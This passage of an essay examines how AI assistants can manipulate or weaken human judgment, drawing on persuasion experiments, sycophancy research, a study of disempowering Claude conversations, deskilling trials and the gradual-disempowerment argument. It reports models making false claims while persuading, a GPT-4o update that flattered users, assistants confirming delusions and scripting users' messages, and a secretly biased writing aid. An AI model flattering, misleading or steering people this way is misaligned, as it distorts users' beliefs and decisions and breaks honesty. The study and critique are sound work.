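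In a milder version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition includes framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions its 90 percent survival rate instead of its 10 percent fatality rate, and few of them would notice why. But people ordinarily call nagging and guilt trips manipulative too, even though both are hard to miss, so Gabriel and colleagues treat covertness as a common feature of manipulation, not a requirement.

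*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) summarises the trickery account as the view that a manipulator induces a fault in someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or other mental states. Mentioning cancer to make Ruth more frightened than her test results warrant would count, whether or not she noticed the tactic. On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person. This covers nagging but leaves out most tricks, so few philosophers think it fully explains manipulation. For chatbots, the trickery account seems the most useful of these accounts because it focuses on whether Ruth's beliefs and fears fit the evidence.

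Tricking someone normally requires intent, though, and it is doubtful that a chatbot intends anything. *Alignment of Language Agents* holds that a system's behaviour can be manipulative without intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that human manipulators need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, as long as they aim at some result and are reckless about how they get it.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider incentives, covertness and harm as well as intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's state of mind. A video recommender rewarded for viewing time has such a path, because the videos it shows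 change what the user wants to watch later. The system may never exploit the path, perhaps because it had too little training. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system only when it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. This is difficult to establish for a language model, because researchers can't inspect its picture of the world.

Intent matters for blame and for predicting whether a system will do the same thing again. It matters less for Ruth's autonomy, because an exaggerated fear of bread distorts her decision just as much whether someone planned the exaggeration or training happened to reward it.

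### How far an AI can move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, much larger than earlier research on persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue one side, and then rated their agreement again. A typical set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

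The researchers varied several things that might make a model more persuasive:

- **Prompting**, meaning the written instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 27 percent. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction.
- **Post-training**, meaning further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that one. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. It brought a small model that can run on a laptop level with a version of GPT-4o.
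- **Personalisation**, meaning information about the listener's views and, in some versions, her age, gender and politics. It added only 0.43 points on average.

The personalisation result should reassure people who fear that an assistant will use their personality to find an argument they can't resist. The post-training result is less reassuring, because it means people with modest resources can make a model highly persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original shift in their views.

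The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81 percent of their checkable claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker that the researchers had validated against professionals. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combination of settings, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and six or seven of them were false.

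In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared leading models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI.

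| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to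 about 12.

The AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

Much of this effect wears off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, in most cases ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nor was there a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants had also been paid to have a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long unpaid. One conversation with a persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to greatly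 change anyone's politics. People who talk to an assistant daily might be affected more, but neither study tested that.

### Can facts manipulate?

No definition of manipulation fits these experiments well. The most successful models gave people relevant claims, which looks like an appeal to reason, and didn't obviously penalize anyone who disagreed. Participants could see that their partner was arguing for a position, even if they didn't know what kind of partner it was. Only the false claims might count as trickery, and even they are a poor fit, because they seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model in 2025 to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

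In a footnote, Gabriel and colleagues consider a related case in which someone invites a friend to the beach because the weather is nice, when it isn't. They doubt that this is rational persuasion because, although the friend uses her reason, she is deliberating on something that only looks like a reason. By the same standard, a conversation with 15 true claims and seven false ones is only partly rational persuasion, and the listener can't tell whether the true claims or the false ones persuaded her.

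The 2026 data suggest that people can't tell when a partner is making false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with changes of mind about as strongly as true ones. So although participants were weighing reasons, this did little to protect them from bad ones.

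The AI's effect on people's opinions lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed without much scrutiny usually fade faster, which suggests that the AI did not simply overwhelm people. The human persuaders who made more claims also tended to change opinions more. If the sheer number of arguments makes persuasion manipulative, the same standard would apply to champion debaters, even though they argue more slowly than the AI.

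"Manipulation" is therefore probably the wrong word for the accurate part of what these models did. But the results show that giving people reasons respects their autonomy only if they have some chance of testing those reasons. Ruth can't check 37 claims about gluten in 15 minutes, but she could ask which two matter most and look those up before she changes her diet.

### Influence by agreement

The models in these experiments argued for a position the researchers had chosen. An ordinary assistant can also influence people by telling them they are already right.

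Training on human approval can encourage an assistant to agree with users even when they are wrong. Developers show people alternative answers, ask which they prefer, and use the choices to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the preference model learns to score those answers higher, and the training rewards agreement. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is an incentive, which can exist without intent.

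OpenAI accidentally demonstrated this effect on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse plainly bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good.

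In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other humans did. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one were afterwards more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again, so training on their ratings will tend to make models more sycophantic.

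### Situational disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Anthropic was studying its own product. Sharma and McCain worked there, and Claude models rated the conversations.

The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. For example, if she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above nature, contrary to her own values, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

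Disempowerment in this sense differs from epistemic autonomy. Deferring to an assistant doesn't count as disempowerment if the resulting belief is true and the person's values are intact. Ruth could therefore copy down a correct diagnosis without thinking and not be disempowered, yet count as disempowered after reasoning carefully from a misprinted lab report. The concept also differs from gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions.

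A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Confirming a delusion, for example, counted as severe reality distortion. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement.

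Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study gives severe rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5 percent, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

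In the worst conversations, the assistant told users that their suspicions of organised surveillance were "CONFIRMED", declared that their partners were narcissists, or wrote every message they sent to someone they were courting. Some users sent the messages and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they found signs that users had acted against their values. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

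Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated", since they ask for verdicts and scripts and seldom object to what they get. But the company benefits from this description, and its own data complicate it. Claude most often risked distorting someone's picture of reality by sycophantically endorsing it. A person who asks "am I wrong?" has invited an opinion, but she hasn't agreed to be told "no" regardless of the facts.

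Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. It stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

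Disempowerment potential rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know what caused the rise. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Other companies' assistants may behave differently.

### Emotional attachment

Sharma and colleagues expected emotional attachment to make disempowerment more likely, for instance because a user might put pleasing the AI ahead of her own interests. Severe attachment, such as a user writing that she didn't know who she was without the AI, appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Attached users most often treated the assistant as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. The stronger the attachment, the more often a conversation showed disempowerment potential, and the more often that potential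 seemed to have turned into actual harm. This is only a correlation, and the same model judged both attachment and disempowerment from the same transcript. But Gabriel and colleagues had predicted the mechanism, arguing that someone who depends emotionally on an assistant may hand her decisions over to it, which undermines her autonomy even if nobody meant to manipulate her.

A controlled experiment gives some idea of what causes such dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally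 dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed at first to reduce dependence compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, whichever version they had. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Every group used ChatGPT, a general assistant, so the experiment can't show how these people would have fared without a chatbot, or with an app designed to act as a girlfriend.

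## Does long use of AI weaken judgment, in individuals and in societies?

To find out whether using an AI weakens people's own judgment, researchers have to test them without it. The main worry is deskilling, or losing an ability through lack of practice. Calculators did this to mental arithmetic, and few people mind. Someone who has asked an assistant about every symptom for two years might mind more if they could no longer tell when its advice was odd.

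### What people can do once the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants worked through fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a sidebar running GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each session took about 15 minutes or less.

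| Final problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule excluded 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a pretest that everyone took unaided. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping problems was no longer statistically significant.

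In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less from the start, although their pretest scores were similar.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working without AI feel harder. Annoyance at losing a useful tool could produce the same pattern. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* describes the result as an erosion of motivation, but the study didn't retest participants the next day, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

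Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied students who had more reason to try. Their randomised trial in autumn 2023 involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took up four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers.

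KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary version of ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17 percent worse on a later test without AI. The tutoring group solved 127 percent more practice problems and then did about as well on the test as the textbook group. So hints prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice brought no extra learning. Students who judged their progress by their practice scores would have greatly overestimated it. The trial covers one school and a 2023 model, and it shows students failing to gain a skill, not losing one they already had.

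The best-known evidence on the loss of an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious tissue on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and counted how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after.

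That is six fewer patients in every hundred, a large drop if the software caused it. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomise, so the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial found no detectable overall decline in doctors' ability to find polyps after a period of using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of procedures before using the AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Experienced doctors stayed between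 27 and 28 percent throughout. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse at the end than at the start. Individually, six doctors did worse, five did better and two stayed about the same.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on a tool that didn't improve their results. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The two studies are compatible if AI changes how attentively doctors look, rather than what they are able to see. A doctor who stopped using the software could then recover, but most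 clinics that buy it will presumably keep using it.

### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Losing a skill does not always make a person less autonomous. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a field such as medicine or finance. It requires competence in the field and values that are really one's own. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she writes better programs with an assistant. She has lost some autonomy in coding but gained some in pursuing her larger goals.

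Buijsman and colleagues worry more about the ability to tell when a tool is failing. Radiologists learn that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold their breath, and they can see this happening and pause. Users of AI systems seldom get such warnings, so they have to rely on their own knowledge of the field to decide when to overrule the system, and deskilling weakens that knowledge. They also cite research in which doctors became less sure of their own diagnoses after relying on AI, which would make the doctors slower to overrule the AI even when they were right.

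The programmer is in a better position than the colonoscopist because her code will often crash or fail a test if it is wrong, while a missed polyp goes unnoticed for years. A person can most safely lose a skill when mistakes will show up without it and the tool will be available whenever she needs it. Ruth doesn't need to know how to measure antibodies, but it would be riskier for her to stop noticing that she still feels ill on the diet her assistant recommended.

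Values may be harder to recover than skills, because people may not notice that their values have changed. Buijsman and colleagues fear that such changes accumulate over years. They cite an experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors when they later worked without it. The experiment tested only one further task, and a habit of misreading images is quite different from a change in values, so the fear is still mostly a prediction.

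One recommendation is to give people work of their own instead of making them check the AI's. In one breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI read each scan separately, and a warning from either sent the patient for more tests. Together they found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising because she never saw the AI's answer before reading the scan herself.

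### When millions use the same assistant

A society's collective decisions can get worse even if every person in it makes better decisions. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. (This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.) Now suppose they all copy an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time. The majority will then be right only 80 percent of the time, even though each voter is right more often than before.

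Real voters read the same newspapers and copy their friends, so they have less independence to lose than the voters in the example. But the example still shows why no voter can fix the problem alone. A voter who stops copying the assistant becomes 20 points less accurate and changes the result only if the vote is very close.

Using several companies' models would add less variety than one might hope. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. People who take ideas from a model also write more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more.

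AI assistants can also make people's opinions more alike, which could do more harm than similar metaphors. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant secretly biased towards one answer. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that answer. Buijsman and colleagues report that only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't. If one company's assistant had a slight bias, it could push millions of people in the same direction, and few would complain.

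Few people seem to let AI decide their vote. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, but only about 1 in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. This is reassuring about deference but less so about correlated errors, because thousands of voters who reason carefully from the same wrong summary will still make the same mistakes.

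In their 2020 report *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues called what is at risk "epistemic security", meaning a society's capacity to form reliable shared beliefs, for example about whether a vaccine works. A country can have excellent scientists and still lack it if citizens can't tell which sources to trust. An accurate assistant that people of all parties used could improve epistemic security by giving them the same facts, but it would also create a single point of failure. If the developer made a mistake or deliberately altered the assistant's answers, society would need people who still checked facts in other ways.

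### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues go much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions simply because AI replaces people in running them, even if no AI plots to take over. In outline, their argument has five steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.
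2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at this work, competition pushes organisations to use it. A firm or country that refuses falls behind.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. People could still push back through voting, spending and public argument, but these weaken too, because a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that employ few people can still lobby governments, for instance, and AI-made media can shape what voters want.
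5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process, even if most of them would like to.

Independent judgment matters most at the fourth step. Citizens can resist only if they notice what is happening, agree that it is bad and trust themselves enough to act. If they rely on AI to tell them how the economy or the government is doing, they may do none of these. Poor judgment can also speed up the second step if managers hand decisions to AI because they no longer feel able to make them.

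Liu and colleagues overreach when they present their experiments as cognitive evidence for a gradual disempowerment hypothesis. A six-point drop on fraction problems, minutes after people lose access to an AI, is very weak evidence about whether citizens will be able to govern a country in 2040.

History gives some support to the third step. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude make a similar point about coups, which have always needed soldiers and officials willing to cooperate. If AI can do their work, their refusal can no longer stop a coup.

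Critics mostly doubt the move from the third step to the fifth. Retired people don't work, yet they keep their votes and savings, and governments court them. If AI systems do what their users ask, people could ask them to monitor institutions, explain what is going wrong and help organise a response. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that AI systems that faithfully serve their owners don't necessarily serve the public, just as giving every company an honest lawyer doesn't produce good laws. And retired people live in states that still depend on everyone else's work.

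This reply shows that obedient AI isn't enough to prevent disempowerment, but not that disempowerment is likely. How likely it is depends on whether people act while they still have power, which depends partly on how well they can judge, with or without AI, when they are losing it.

### What developers promise

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, includes a section called "Preserving epistemic autonomy". It comes right after a section on illegitimate concentrations of power, and the document treats such concentrations and damage to epistemic autonomy as threats to the structures that let a society govern itself.

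Askell and colleagues accept dependence on AI, like dependence on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and people's trust in it is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". These conditions are close to what Zagzebski and Lange ask of someone who defers to an authority. The second is harder to meet, since people in the Wharton experiments often followed the AI when it was wrong. Claude could help by saying how sure it is or which claim to check first, but Askell and colleagues leave the method to Claude's judgment.

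It also offers a rule of thumb for manipulation. Claude should be suspicious of its own influence if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if it expects the person to be upset on finding out. This rule would catch secret flattery, but it might not catch a model that openly overwhelms someone with arguments, the method that worked best in the persuasion experiments.

OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version with the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is built around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,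 choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that models shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear. They may take a side when someone asks, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

The Spec also warns against the opposite mistake. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allows a model to point out that a user could later regret sending an angry email, but not to treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

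The two companies' rules overlap a good deal, but OpenAI's rule against flattery is easier to test. A researcher can ask a model the same question while posing as people with opposite views, and see whether its answer changes. Anthropic's standard concerns the user's trust, which is hard to judge from a transcript. But a model could pass every flattery test and still leave its users dependent, if its answers were frank and so often right that users stopped checking them.

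Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The closest thing to an independent test, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), predates both documents. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues scored AI assistants on six behaviours, such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user, and found low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values.
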